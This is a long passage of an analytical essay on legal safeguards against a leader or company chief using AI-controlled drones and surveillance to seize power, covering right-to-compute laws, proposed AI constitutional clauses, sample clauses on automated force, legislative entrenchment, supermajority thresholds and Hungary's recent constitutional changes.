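Lawmakers in several states have since promoted a "right to compute", which limits how the government regulates computing but not how it uses computing itself. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) lets state and local bodies restrict the private use of computers, including AI, only when the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. The governor signed it on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). An earlier version of the bill would have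 required operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI. The enacted text requires only a risk management policy, which the operator may write after putting the system into service.

Montana's act is an ordinary statute. A proposal in New Hampshire would have added a similar right to the state constitution, stating that it "shall not be infringed". It needed approval from two thirds of voters in November 2026, but the House rejected it by voice vote on January 7, 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). New Hampshire General Court's *CACR6 (2025) Detail* (2025) records a 17 to 0 committee vote against it. Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* counted five such measures in four states, including New Hampshire's, most based on a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange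 Council, a conservative policy group. An Idaho measure failed in committee, as Gizmodo reported.

Supporters of a right to compute want the government to bear the burden of proof. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* argues that the government should have to justify each new restriction, and that it should punish unlawful conduct instead of regulating the tool. Such a right could protect citizens against a ruler who wanted to keep the best AI for himself. But it would also help the head of an AI company who was planning a power grab, because a state that wanted to cap private drone fleets or require off-switches would have to prove its case in court, possibly before it had any evidence of a plot. Montana's list of compelling interests includes preventing fraud and harmful deepfakes but not preventing a private army, although the list is open-ended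 and a judge would probably accept that interest too.

### Clauses that name AI

Greece has gone further than these states by proposing a clause about AI itself. In May 2026, Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis put forward a constitutional revision that includes a new Article 5B. Under the proposal, AI "shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", with its risks reduced and its benefits realized, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The government's lead lawmaker on the revision called the changes a long-term guardrail.

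The clause is still a proposal. In September it received 161 votes in the 300-seat parliament, with 95 against and 37 members voting "present", according to Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026). The opposition parties had refused their consent in July, as News.gr's *Στην επόμενη Βουλή θα κριθεί η τύχη της Αναθεώρησης του Συντάγματος* (2026) reported. If the proposal had received 180 votes, it would have needed only a simple majority in the next parliament, but now it needs 180 there. That is still possible, because Skai.gr interprets the "present" votes as a refusal to take a position for now.

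An opinion piece in the newspaper To Vima warned that a reference to AI could be a mere placeholder, because constitutions exist to structure power and constrain authority. The proposed wording supports that concern, since it doesn't specify who must reduce the risks, what is prohibited or who can complain. A government that bought an AI surveillance system could claim that it serves the prosperity of society. Greek judges might still derive protections from the clause, as Spanish judges did from Article 18(4), but that article at least required the legislature to set limits.

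A Californian proposal is narrower, with stronger consequences for a breach. On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Maggy Krell introduced a constitutional amendment to stop AI from replacing human decisions in the state's lawmaking, according to Focal News' *California Assemblymember Maggy Krell Proposes Constitutional Amendment to Bar AI* (2026). It would invalidate any law that a machine had drafted. Opponents of a law would therefore have a reason to enforce the rule, but they would have trouble proving a breach. Legislators already use chatbots to help write bills, and someone can edit the result and call it their own.

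Kazakhstan's new constitution illustrates the risk of relying on data rights alone. Article 21 protects personal data from unlawful collection and use, "including through digital technologies", according to The Caspian Post's *New Kazakhstan Constitution Guarantees Protection of Personal Data*. Amnesty International's *Kazakhstan* (2026) called the same constitution a blatant attempt to concentrate presidential power. FIDH's *Kazakhstan* reports that the authorities released the first draft on January 30, 2026 and held the referendum on March 15. ANKASAM's *New Constitution* puts the vote in favour at 87.15 percent. Article 21 restrains only "unlawful" collection, and a president who dominates the legislature can strongly influence what is lawful.

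### A clause on force and surveillance

Nearly all of these provisions protect a person's data or mind, and none settles who may command armed machines. Drafters have to look for that in older articles on armies. Article 87a(4) of Germany's Basic Law, added in 1968, lets the government use soldiers against organized and armed insurgents in an extreme emergency, but the government must stop if either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat demands it. The article names no weapon, so it can be applied to drones as well as tanks. However, this safeguard depends on soldiers obeying the constitution when a chamber tells them to stop.

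The sample clause has one aim, which is to prevent anyone from using AI-directed force or mass surveillance against the population unless more than one branch of government authorizes it. The shortest version states this aim as a principle.

> No single branch of government may turn automated force or mass surveillance against the population.

This wording should remain relevant, since "automated" would cover whatever replaces today's AI. If a president surrounded parliament with armed drones and announced that the people inside were insurgents, not part of "the population", a constitutional court could reject that label, and the breadth of the principle would help it do so. But the president would not have needed anyone's approval beforehand, so the court would rule only after the drones were in position. The principle is useful for interpreting other rules but would do little during a coup.

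A prohibition can be more exact about who is bound and what they may not do.

> The armed forces, the police and the intelligence services may not use artificial intelligence to choose people inside the country as targets of force, or to monitor the population's communications or movements in general, unless both a statute and a court order permit the particular operation.

Having an operator approve each target the software has chosen would not get around this text, because the AI would still have done the choosing. But the prohibition binds only three named services, so a government could avoid it by paying a company to fly the drones or buying the results of the company's surveillance. US agencies have already bought phone location data from commercial brokers in cases where they might have needed a warrant to demand it from a phone company. The obvious fix is to bind every public authority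 and "anyone acting for it or with its help". The term "artificial intelligence" is also a weak point, because lawyers would argue over whether a given targeting program qualified, much as Emotiv argued that its data were no longer personal.

The longest version creates duties for particular institutions and people.

> No one may use automated systems to use force against people inside the country, or to keep the population under surveillance, until the legislature has approved the particular operation by a recorded vote and the constitutional court has confirmed that the approval is lawful. Each approval must name the purpose, the place, the person in command and the date it ends. Either body may stop the operation at any time. Whoever supplies or operates the systems must keep them inactive without both approvals. Any resident or the ombudsman may ask a court to enforce this article.

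In this text, the power to stop an operation comes from Article 87a(4) of Germany's Basic Law, and the ombudsman's right to sue comes from the constitutions of Portugal and Spain. The text needs no implementing statute. It also binds suppliers, so a company would have a legal reason to refuse, and developers could design the systems to require both approvals.

A president with a loyal legislative majority can get around the clause. The legislature approves an "operation to preserve public order" covering the whole country, names the president as commander and renews the approval whenever it expires. The court should refuse, because an operation with no limits is not a particular one. If the president's party has also filled the court, both approvals are formalities, and the president needs only a few hundred loyal legislators and judges to approve his actions on the record. Some of them may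 hesitate, so the clause is still an obstacle, but a much weaker one than approval by two independent branches. Requiring the consent of part of the opposition would help more, but it would also let a small party block a justified operation.

The duty would also be the most harmful version in a real emergency. Police may need an automated system to stop a gunman, and an army must be able to fight invaders on its own soil without waiting for a vote. But a plotter could use any exception as a pretext. The least bad answer is probably to let commanders act at once against an attack in progress but make them switch the systems off within hours if either approval is missing. A plotter might need only those hours, so the exception should cover no more machines than are needed to stop such an attack.

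## How far an ordinary statute can bind later majorities

A constitutional clause can take years to adopt, so most AI safeguards will begin as ordinary statutes. If such a statute forbids its own repeal without a two-thirds vote, that rule has no effect in most legal systems, because a legislature normally can't bind its successors. If two statutes conflict and no reading reconciles them, courts apply the later one.

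A later statute can repeal an earlier one without mentioning it, which lawyers call implied repeal. A British act of 1919 set the compensation for land bought compulsorily and provided that inconsistent terms in other acts would have no effect. The Housing Act 1925 set lower compensation for slum land, and in *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934) the Court of Appeal applied the 1925 terms.

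An executive can try to escape a safeguard by arguing that a later statute impliedly repealed it. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress authorized military force against those responsible. The Bush administration later argued that this had also authorized wiretaps without the warrants that a 1978 surveillance law required. Congress responded in 2008 by requiring any such authorization to be express. English judges have created a similar protection. In *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002), Lord Justice Laws held that Parliament can repeal a "constitutional statute", such as the Human Rights Act, but only in express words.

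### The dispute over binding successors

Posner and Vermeule (2002) argued in *Legislative Entrenchment* that the United States should drop the rule that a legislature cannot bind its successors. Their example is a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to lift the ban. A later simple majority could apparently repeal the requirement first and then the ban. They solved this by also requiring a two-thirds majority to repeal the requirement itself.

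Posner and Vermeule found nothing in the US Constitution that forbids Congress from entrenching a statute with a voting rule. Congress may pass sunset clauses, which also set in advance what a later Congress must do to get the result it wants. It could also replace a park's smooth paths with gravel, which would keep bicycles out until someone paid to repave them. Posner and Vermeule saw no good reason to allow the gravel but forbid the voting rule. They also thought entrenchment had benefits, such as cheaper borrowing for a government that can't easily repudiate its debts.

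In a passage quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport objected that a binding statute would work as a constitutional amendment without going through the amendment procedure. Posner and Vermeule replied that an entrenched statute, unlike an amendment, still has to obey the constitution. John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky feared what temporary radical majorities might lock in, but Posner and Vermeule answered that a reckless majority can already abolish the military or give away the treasury.

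For safeguards against a power grab, Roberts and Chemerinsky have the better argument. If a simple majority could lock in a cap on the drones one person may command, a president's party could also lock in his sole command of all of them. The winners of the next election could rebuild an abolished army, but they would need a two-thirds vote to repeal that law.

Enforcement is a further problem. Posner and Vermeule took no position on whether courts should enforce entrenched statutes, and Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, thought this omission made their case incoherent. Doran (2018), in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, argued that the question hardly arises for Congress. The Constitution lets each chamber set its own procedures, so if a later Congress passes a repeal by simple majority and treats it as valid, the repeal is valid in practice.

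Doran called a rule that strictly binds a later majority "hard entrenchment" and doubted that federal law contains any. "Soft entrenchment", which only makes change more difficult, is very common. It can be very weak. In 2011, Congress capped much of its own spending for ten years, but each of the next three Congresses relaxed the caps.

### When a rule about lawmaking binds

Some courts have enforced "manner and form" rules, which govern how a legislature must pass a law. In 1929 the parliament of New South Wales, an Australian state, enacted a provision requiring a referendum to abolish its upper house. The provision also required a referendum for its own repeal, the device Posner and Vermeule described in 2002. Labor, which wanted to abolish the upper house, won the 1930 election. Both houses then passed one bill to repeal the provision and another to abolish the upper house, without holding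 a referendum.

Members of the upper house sued and won. On final appeal in London, the Privy Council relied on an imperial statute of 1865 in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932). That statute let colonial legislatures change their own constitutions, but only in the "manner and form" that the law in force required. The referendum requirement was binding because this higher law backed it. When the referendum was finally held in 1961, voters kept the upper house.

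The UK Parliament has no such law above it. The Parliament Act 1911 allows the House of Commons, after a delay, to pass most bills without the consent of the House of Lords, but not a bill to extend a parliament beyond five years. In *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005), supporters of fox-hunting challenged a hunting ban that the Commons had passed this way. Nine judges unanimously upheld the ban.

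The judges were less united on whether a Commons majority could carry out something close to a self-coup in two steps. It would first delete the exception for extending a parliament's life and then postpone the next election, both times without the Lords' consent. According to a UK Parliament library note on the case, Lord Bingham thought this would be lawful and that even an express ban on amendment could not limit a later Parliament. Lord Nicholls thought the exception implicitly ruled out this route too. Lord Steyn went further, suggesting that Parliament could require a two-thirds vote in both houses for a particular purpose and that courts could not then ignore the requirement. The judges didn't need to settle these questions to decide the case, so a British drafter can't rely on their views.

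### The Fixed-term Parliaments Act

The UK's *Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011* required a two-thirds vote of the Commons to call an early election, but it didn't require a two-thirds vote to change that rule. The Act took away the prime minister's power to choose the election date. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats had just formed a coalition, and neither wanted the other to end it at a convenient moment. Elections would take place every five years unless two thirds of all members of the Commons, 434 of 650, voted for an early one, or the government lost a confidence vote by simple majority and no government won the confidence of the Commons within 14 days.

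| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2017 | Early election under the 2011 Act | 522 | 13 | Passed |
| 4 September 2019 | Same | 298 | 56 | Failed |
| 9 September 2019 | Same | 293 | 46 | Failed |
| 28 October 2019 | Same | 299 | 70 | Failed |
| 29 October 2019 | One-off statute, needing a simple majority | 438 | 20 | Passed |

In 2017 the rule made no difference because the opposition was willing to fight an election. In 2019 Boris Johnson, leading a minority government, lost three votes on an early election in eight weeks. He then introduced a short bill that set an election for 12 December regardless of the 2011 Act. It passed the Commons in a day and became law two days later. The bill won more than the 434 votes the Act would have required, but by then two smaller opposition parties had signalled support for an early election, so Labour could no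 longer count on blocking one.

Still, the eight weeks mattered because Johnson's opponents used them to pass a law requiring him to ask the European Union for more time rather than leave without a deal on 31 October. An immediate election could have prevented them from enforcing it. Johnson also suspended Parliament for five weeks, using a power that the 2011 Act had expressly left unchanged, but the Supreme Court annulled the suspension.

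The *Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022* (UK Parliament, 2022) repealed the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 and revived the old power to dissolve Parliament. Strong (2022), in *The intention behind the repeal of the Fixed-term Parliaments Act*, saw the repeal as an attempt to strengthen the executive. But in a debate reproduced in *Cabinet Office* (Lewis, 2022), the minister in charge pointed out that Labour had also promised repeal. The two-thirds rule had lasted ten and a half years and lost the support of both main parties.

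### Organic laws in France and Spain

The French and Spanish constitutions provide for organic laws, which are statutes that bind later majorities on subjects the constitution lists. In Spain, passing, amending or repealing an organic law takes an absolute majority of the lower house, which is 176 of its 350 members. In France, the National Assembly needs an absolute majority of its members only if it overrides the Senate, but the Constitutional Council must review every organic law before it takes effect. That review might hinder a government planning a power grab more than the vote would.

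A legislature can't make just any law organic. Spain's Constitutional Court held in 1981 that organic laws may cover only the subjects listed in the constitution, because otherwise a temporary majority could entrench ordinary policy. AI safeguards would often qualify, because the Spanish list includes fundamental rights and the constitution separately calls for an organic law on the basic organization of the military. Limits on AI surveillance and on the command of armed drones could therefore go into organic laws without a constitutional amendment.

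Organic-law status would give a statute only modest protection, because a bare majority of all members can pass or repeal an organic law. Spain's amnesty for Catalan separatists bitterly divided the country, yet it passed as an organic law in May 2024 by 177 votes to 172. Hungary's cardinal laws require a two-thirds majority.

### The Senate filibuster

The US Senate's own Rule XXII requires 60 of 100 votes to end debate on most business, and two thirds of those voting to end debate on a change to the rules. Another rule keeps all the Senate's rules in force from one Congress to the next. In 2002 Posner and Vermeule cited these rules as a working example of entrenchment that later Senates had obeyed.

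In November 2013 the Senate's Democratic majority stopped obeying Rule XXII's supermajority requirement for ending debate on most nominations. Its leader asserted that a simple majority was enough. The presiding officer ruled against him, as the text required, and 52 senators voted to overturn the ruling. The text of Rule XXII stayed the same, but the Senate had a new precedent for what it meant. Republicans used the same method in 2017 for Supreme Court nominees. Doran was therefore right that a determined majority can change the rule.

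Yet neither party used those occasions to end the filibuster for ordinary bills. In January 2022, two Democrats joined all the Republicans to block a Democratic proposal for a voting rights exception. Senators have an obvious reason to keep the filibuster, since they expect to be in the minority again. A leader who intends never to lose another election has no such reason, so this kind of protection is weakest against a power grab.

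### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's experience shows that an AI statute may not last long even when nobody is trying to seize power. In May 2024 the state passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Its duties were to start on 1 February 2026, but a special legislative session in August 2025 postponed them to 30 June 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated*, 2025). The AI company xAI sued in April 2026, and a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

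Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on 14 May, 13 days after its introduction (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The 2024 law had required steps to prevent discrimination, whereas the new one mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system has influenced a decision and lets people who are refused ask for a human review. Its duties start on 1 January 2027. In October the attorney general was still preparing the detailed rules, and enforcement remained suspended because of the lawsuit (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

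The original duties therefore never took effect. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been ahead of his time. The same procedure could have undone a limit on armed drones just as quickly.

### Protection without a lock

Some ordinary statutes last for generations anyway. Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguished formal entrenchment from functional entrenchment, in which a law changes the political forces around it so that repeal becomes unlikely. The most familiar way for a law to do this is to create beneficiaries. In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress and had promised for seven years to repeal Barack Obama's health care law, but their attempt failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51, after millions of people had gained insurance under the law. *Superstatutory Entrenchment*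 (2011) examines a related theory, that some statutes become almost constitutional because social movements and the agencies implementing them keep defending them.

A limit on automated force has weaker political support than a law that pays benefits, because it helps everyone only a little and pays nobody. Drafters can partly make up for this by giving particular people, such as state governors or senior opposition legislators, the power to authorize or refuse an operation. Those people would then have a reason to oppose repeal, since they would lose that power.

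A watchdog also needs money that its opponents can't withhold. Congress funded the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the central bank so that it wouldn't depend on yearly budgets, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting head, a presidential appointee, said he would not request the next payment and told staff to stop work. Congress cut the maximum payment by almost half that July. Independent funding had protected the bureau from a hostile budget committee, but it couldn't stop a hostile director from turning down the money. An AI watchdog would need a director whom the president can't replace at will, and US courts may not allow that.

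Legislators can also attach a rule to a law that must pass regularly. The Hyde Amendment, which restricts federal money for abortions, has never been permanent law, but Congress has attached it to spending acts every year since 1976. Opponents have repeatedly had to choose between accepting it and risking the whole act. A determined majority can still leave such a rule out of the next act.

A safer approach is to make the dangerous power expire unless the legislature renews it. Since 1689 English law has forbidden a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and the legislation behind British military discipline lapses unless Parliament keeps renewing it. If it lapsed, officers would lose the legal means to punish disobedience. That threat works on an army of people, but drones need no discipline law. For drones, the statute would have to require software authorizations that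 expire on the same date as the legal power, with someone outside the executive issuing the new ones.

### What a statute can do during a power grab

A statute can't stop a leader who has a disciplined majority. But repealing it requires a bill, unlike cancelling a Pentagon directive, and that gives the opposition, the press and the courts some warning. The warning may be short, since Johnson's election bill took three days and Colorado's replacement law took 13. Drafters can lengthen it a little by providing that no later act overrides the safeguard unless that act expressly names the safeguard. Courts may treat such a provision only as a guide to interpretation, but that is enough to defeat many claims that a vague emergency law implicitly authorized what the president wanted.

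A statute also makes clear to officials what they may not do. Under the Posse Comitatus Act, anyone who uses the army to enforce domestic law without legal authority commits a crime. Any Congress since 1878 could have repealed this ordinary statute, but in 2021 Congress extended it to the navy, the marines and the space force. Its exceptions are wide, above all the Insurrection Act, which largely lets the president decide when troops are needed. But an officer can refuse an order outside those exceptions by citing a law rather than his own opinion, and he knows that a later government could prosecute him for obeying.

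AI replaces many of the people who would have to obey a law meant to bind later majorities. Engineers will still maintain the systems, at least for a while, so a statute should apply to them directly. The statute could make it a crime to disable a two-person authorization requirement, and forbid suppliers to deliver software without that requirement until 90 days after any repeal. A hostile majority could also abolish the waiting period, but it would have to vote to do so openly while the systems still required a second person's authorization.

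## Setting the size of the majority needed for repeal

Drafters who can put a safeguard in a constitution, or in a statute that the constitution protects, still have to decide how large a majority should be able to repeal it. Suppose a chamber has N seats and repeal needs a share q of them. The votes needed are qN, rounded up to a whole number, and the blocking minority is

N − (votes needed) + 1

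Hungary's parliament has one chamber with 199 seats, so a two-thirds vote takes 133 members and 67 can block it.

| Share needed | Votes to pass | Votes to block |
|---|---|---|
| Three fifths | 120 | 80 |
| Two thirds | 133 | 67 |
| Three quarters | 150 | 50 |
| Four fifths | 160 | 40 |

Raising the majority needed for repeal from two thirds to four fifths makes repeal harder for someone plotting a power grab, but in a 199-member legislature it also lets 40 members preserve a rule that the other 159 think is wrong.

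Drafters also have to decide whether the required share is of all members or only of those present. Hungary requires two thirds of all members for a constitutional amendment. For its cardinal laws, which cover subjects the constitution lists, it requires only two thirds of the members present (Molnár, 2026, *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét*). If only 100 members attend, the minimum for a vote, 67 votes are enough. A government could lower the number of votes it needs by provoking a boycott or arresting opponents, so the repeal of a safeguard should always require a share of all members.

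### What theory offers

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, two American economists, gave the standard account of how large a majority to require in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They weighed the harm a person expects from decisions that others make over his objection against the burden of reaching a decision, in time, bargaining and concessions to holdouts. The expected harm falls as the required majority grows, and it reaches zero at unanimity, when he can veto anything. The burden of reaching a decision climbs steeply near unanimity. The best threshold is the one that minimizes the sum of the two.

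Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a simple majority, and they expected different subjects to need different thresholds. Repealing a limit on automated force should require a majority near the top of the range, because people who lose that vote might never get another. But their model can't be used to calculate a threshold, because nobody has measured the two things it weighs, the harm to people who are outvoted and the effort of reaching agreement.

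The argument for a high threshold also assumes that the harm comes mostly from new decisions. The political scientist Douglas Rae showed in 1969 that if a blocked change is as likely to hurt someone as an unwanted one, simple majority rule gives that person the best chance of being on the winning side. A high threshold therefore makes sense only where wrongly repealing a rule is much worse than wrongly delaying its repeal, as it would be for the core of a safeguard against a power grab.

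Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff came closer to specifying a number in *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988). Under simple majority rule, majorities may prefer plan A to plan B, B to C and C to A, so a constitution that a bare majority can amend might never settle. Caplin and Nalebuff proved that such cycles can't happen if every change needs the support of 64 percent of voters. The proof assumes that each voter prefers whichever plan is closest to their own ideal, and that voters' ideals cluster in the middle and thin out in every direction without a second peak (formally, their density is concave over a convex set).

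The proof uses the average of all the voters' ideal positions. Any straight cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the voters, about 36.8 percent, on each side. If more than 63.2 percent prefer one plan to another, the preferred plan must therefore be closer to the average. Each 64 percent vote moves policy closer to that point, so a series of them can't return to an earlier plan. When voters are spread evenly over a convex region with n issues, the exact bound is 1 − (n/(n+1))ⁿ, which is 55.6 percent for two issues and approaches 63.2 percent as the number of issues grows.

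A two-thirds majority meets this threshold, but three fifths may not. The theorem is about stability and doesn't measure how dangerous a particular change is. Its second assumption fails in a country split into two hostile camps, because opinion there has two peaks, and such a country is probably more exposed to a power grab than most. The theorem also applies to shares of voters, while most constitutions define the required majority as a share of seats.

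### The bias towards the status quo

Anthony McGann argued in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority* (2004) that simple majority rule protects minorities better than a supermajority rule does. Majorities are usually coalitions, and a losing group can later offer some of the winners a better deal. A supermajority rule protects only those minorities that like the law as it is, and makes change harder for those that need it. Melissa Schwartzberg, in *Counting the Many* (2014), shared Waldron's objection about unequal votes and added that the people a supermajority rule favours are often not vulnerable. She preferred majority votes combined with delay and public deliberation.

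McGann's mechanism, like Waldron's argument, depends on working democratic institutions, since losers can rebuild a majority only while the winners respect votes. A rule against one-person command does favour the status quo, but that status quo leaves every other law open to change. This reply does not justify requiring a two-thirds vote to change taxes or pensions, as Hungary did.

### How seats defeated the threshold in Hungary

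Fidesz, the party of Viktor Orbán, won 52.7 percent of the list votes in 2010 and 68 percent of the seats, enough to amend the constitution alone. One clause of the constitution required four fifths of members to agree on the procedure for drafting a new one. But two thirds could amend the clause itself, so Fidesz deleted it that July. Posner and Vermeule closed this loophole in their bicycle example by requiring the same majority to change the voting rule. In April 2011 Fidesz passed its new constitution, the Fundamental Law, by 262 votes to 44. Two opposition parties boycotted the process, and there was no referendum.

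According to *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026), the Fundamental Law reserved about 35 areas for cardinal laws, from family policy to taxation. A later government with an ordinary majority could not have changed policy in any of them. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, objected in 2011 that elections would become meaningless if the winners couldn't change important laws of this kind. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) reproduces the passage. The Commission accepted special majorities for the core of fundamental rights, judicial guarantees and parliament's own procedure.

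Fidesz also rewrote the election law in 2011. It cut the number of seats from 386 to 199 and introduced a bonus for parties that win individual districts.

| Election | Winner | Share of list votes | Seats won | All other seats | Seats needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 52.7% | 263 of 386 (68%) | 123 | 129 |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 44.9% | 133 of 199 (67%) | 66 | 67 |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49.3% | 133 of 199 (67%) | 66 | 67 |
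| 2022 | Fidesz | 54.1% | 135 of 199 (68%) | 64 | 67 |
| 2026 | Tisza | About 54% | 141 of 199 (71%) | 58 | 67 |

In 2014 more than half of the list voters chose parties other than Fidesz, but those parties together won one seat too few to block a constitutional amendment. Fidesz then lost two by-elections in 2015, and for about three years it was two seats short of the 133 it needed to amend the constitution alone. In November 2016 it tried to add a ban on resettling asylum seekers, but the amendment got 131 votes and failed. Fidesz won back its 133 seats in April 2018 and passed a similar amendment that June.

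On 12 April 2026 the opposition party Tisza, led by Péter Magyar, won 141 seats, according to a photo caption in ntv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026). Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, noted that the result nearly mirrored that of 2022 with the parties reversed, and attributed the gap between votes and seats to the electoral system's bonus for the winner. Fidesz kept 52 seats, 15 too few to block anything by itself. It had meant its cardinal laws to bind its successors, but its own election law helped Tisza win enough seats to change them. With nine fewer seats, Tisza would have needed votes from other parties for every change to those laws.

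In June Tisza limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past terms, which bars Orbán, who served 20, according to OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026). On 13 July parliament passed the 17th amendment by 139 votes to 6. Fidesz and its ally refused to take part, according to New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026). The amendment removed the president, ended the terms of four of the 15 constitutional judges, and let simple majorities decide on taxes, state assets and farmland. Cardinal laws still govern voting rights, the presidency and the Constitutional Court.

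The Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, welcomed most of this for ordinary policy, but questioned why the draft also removed the two-thirds protection from the laws on the information rights watchdog, parliamentary inquiries and rule by decree in emergencies. *Hungary’s parliament passes amendment of the constitution* (2026), a summary of the final text by the law firm CMS, confirms that a simple majority can now change the framework for freedom of information. This matters for AI safeguards because someone plotting to seize power would want to change rules like a watchdog's powers and the limits on emergency decrees first. Pension law doesn't need the same protection, since changing it would do little to help a plotter.

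The procedure drew criticism even from people who supported the aim. The public had five days to comment. Human Rights Watch (2026) compared the forced retirement of constitutional judges to Fidesz's own changes to the judiciary in 2011. A new 12-year limit for members of parliament will bar 22 of the 52 Fidesz members from standing again. Gizińska noted that any later government with a two-thirds majority could copy the early removal of office-holders. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, thought the president's removal defensible but the reasons given for it far too thin. Fidesz had built its entrenchment with the same majority that later let Tisza undo it, because a threshold sets only the number of votes required.

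Tüske (2026) reported in *A Tisza hozzányúl a választási rendszerhez, korlátozná a hatalmat* that Tisza now plans a more proportional election law, so that any party is less likely to win two thirds of the seats. That would help more than raising the threshold. Under a fully proportional system, a party with 54 percent of the vote would hold about 108 of the 199 seats and would need 25 votes from its opponents to reach two thirds. Where drafters can't change the election law, they could require that the parties voting for repeal together won at least, say, 60 percent of the vote at the last election. None of the five majorities in the table could have met that condition alone. The rule would be unusual, and drafters would have to decide how to count members who leave their party.

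A new constitution is to come first. On 4 December 2026 the government opened a draft law on the drafting procedure for public comment until 15 January. *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt* (Molnár, 2026) reports that a body of 40 would help the government prepare the text. The governing party would nominate ten members, the parliamentary opposition six, parties outside parliament four and civil society groups seven, and the other 13 would come from the legal professions and academia. *Meglepő részletekre hívta fel a figyelmet Török Gábor* (Dózsa, 2026) reports that the analyst Gábor Török was pleasantly surprised because the governing side would have a much smaller share than in 2010. But the body would only assist, and under the present rules Tisza can still adopt a constitution by itself.

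### Thirteen small states

Under Article V of the US Constitution, an amendment normally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and then ratification by three quarters of the states. That means 38 of the 50 states must ratify it, so 13 can block it.

Thirteen states are enough to block a US constitutional amendment, and in the 2020 census the 13 smallest had 14.6 million of the 330.8 million people who live in states, or 4.4 percent. A real blocking group would nearly always represent far more people, because the 13 smallest include states that rarely vote alike, such as Vermont and Wyoming.

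Counting states rather than people also weakens the protection. The 38 smallest states have only about 40 percent of the population, so if Congress proposed deleting a safeguard, states with a minority of the population could in principle ratify the deletion.

### Steps to add to a threshold

Constitutions often combine a voting threshold with a further step. Each added step can slow a leader who needs a safeguard repealed, typically a head of government attempting a self-coup, but not a general or company chief who ignores the safeguard.

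In the Nordic countries, a constitutional amendment must be approved by parliament, or at least submitted to it, before an election and then approved by the newly elected parliament. Norway and Finland require a two-thirds majority after the election. Sweden has traditionally required only a simple majority in both votes, so 175 of its 349 members could rewrite the constitution if they kept their majority at one election. In 2023, a cross-party committee proposed that the second vote should require two thirds of those voting, which would be 233 if all members voted. The reform itself had to go through the old procedure, with votes before and after the September 2026 election.

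An intervening election slows a government that has just won heavily and wants to change the rules while it is popular. It would have prevented the outgoing Bundestag from loosening Germany's debt brake within two weeks in 2025. In Hungary, it would have delayed the 2011 constitution until 2014, when Fidesz won exactly the number of seats it needed. An intervening election does much less against an incumbent who can use AI surveillance and propaganda to win it.

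The delay is a problem when a rule about fast-moving technology turns out to be wrong. In Finland, parliament can pass an amendment by a two-thirds majority without waiting for an election if five sixths of the votes cast declare it urgent. With all 200 members voting, 34 can block this and make the amendment wait. An AI safeguard could use the same exception, since an election would do little to delay a plotter who already had the support of five sixths of parliament.

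A referendum is better suited to the Hungarian problem, because it counts votes directly. In 2014, Fidesz would have had to win over people outside the 45 percent of voters who backed it. A referendum slows a leader whose seats exaggerate his support, but a popular leader may welcome one, particularly in an emergency or where he controls the media. Turnout rules can also distort the result. Hungary treats a referendum as valid only if more than half of the electorate casts a valid vote. In October 2016, 98 percent of valid votes backed Orbán's government on refusing EU migrant quotas, but the referendum failed because only about 41 percent of the electorate had cast a valid vote. *Az ellenzék tehet keresztbe Magyar Péter alkotmányozási terveinek* (2026), an article in Magyar Nemzet, a daily close to Fidesz, warned that the current rules could easily invalidate the vote on Péter Magyar's constitution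 too. When the vote is on repealing a safeguard, a turnout rule favours keeping it, because people who stay at home make the repeal more likely to fail.

A second chamber slows a party that has captured only one house, so its value depends on how its members are chosen. US voters elect a third of the Senate every two years, so one landslide can't replace the whole chamber, and the members of Germany's Bundesrat represent state governments that take office at different times. If voters choose both chambers on the same day under similar rules, the second will usually have the same majority as the first.

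Requiring regional majorities works best against a central government that has little support outside the capital or its home region. It also involves people who may have their own police forces and a reason to resist national command of every armed drone. Article V of the US Constitution counts states regardless of population, whereas Canada requires, for most amendments, the consent of seven of the ten provinces with at least half of the population between them. A similar rule in the United States would stop the 38 smallest states, with 40 percent of the population, from ratifying a repeal on their own, but 13 states could still block a correction.

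## Clauses that no majority may repeal

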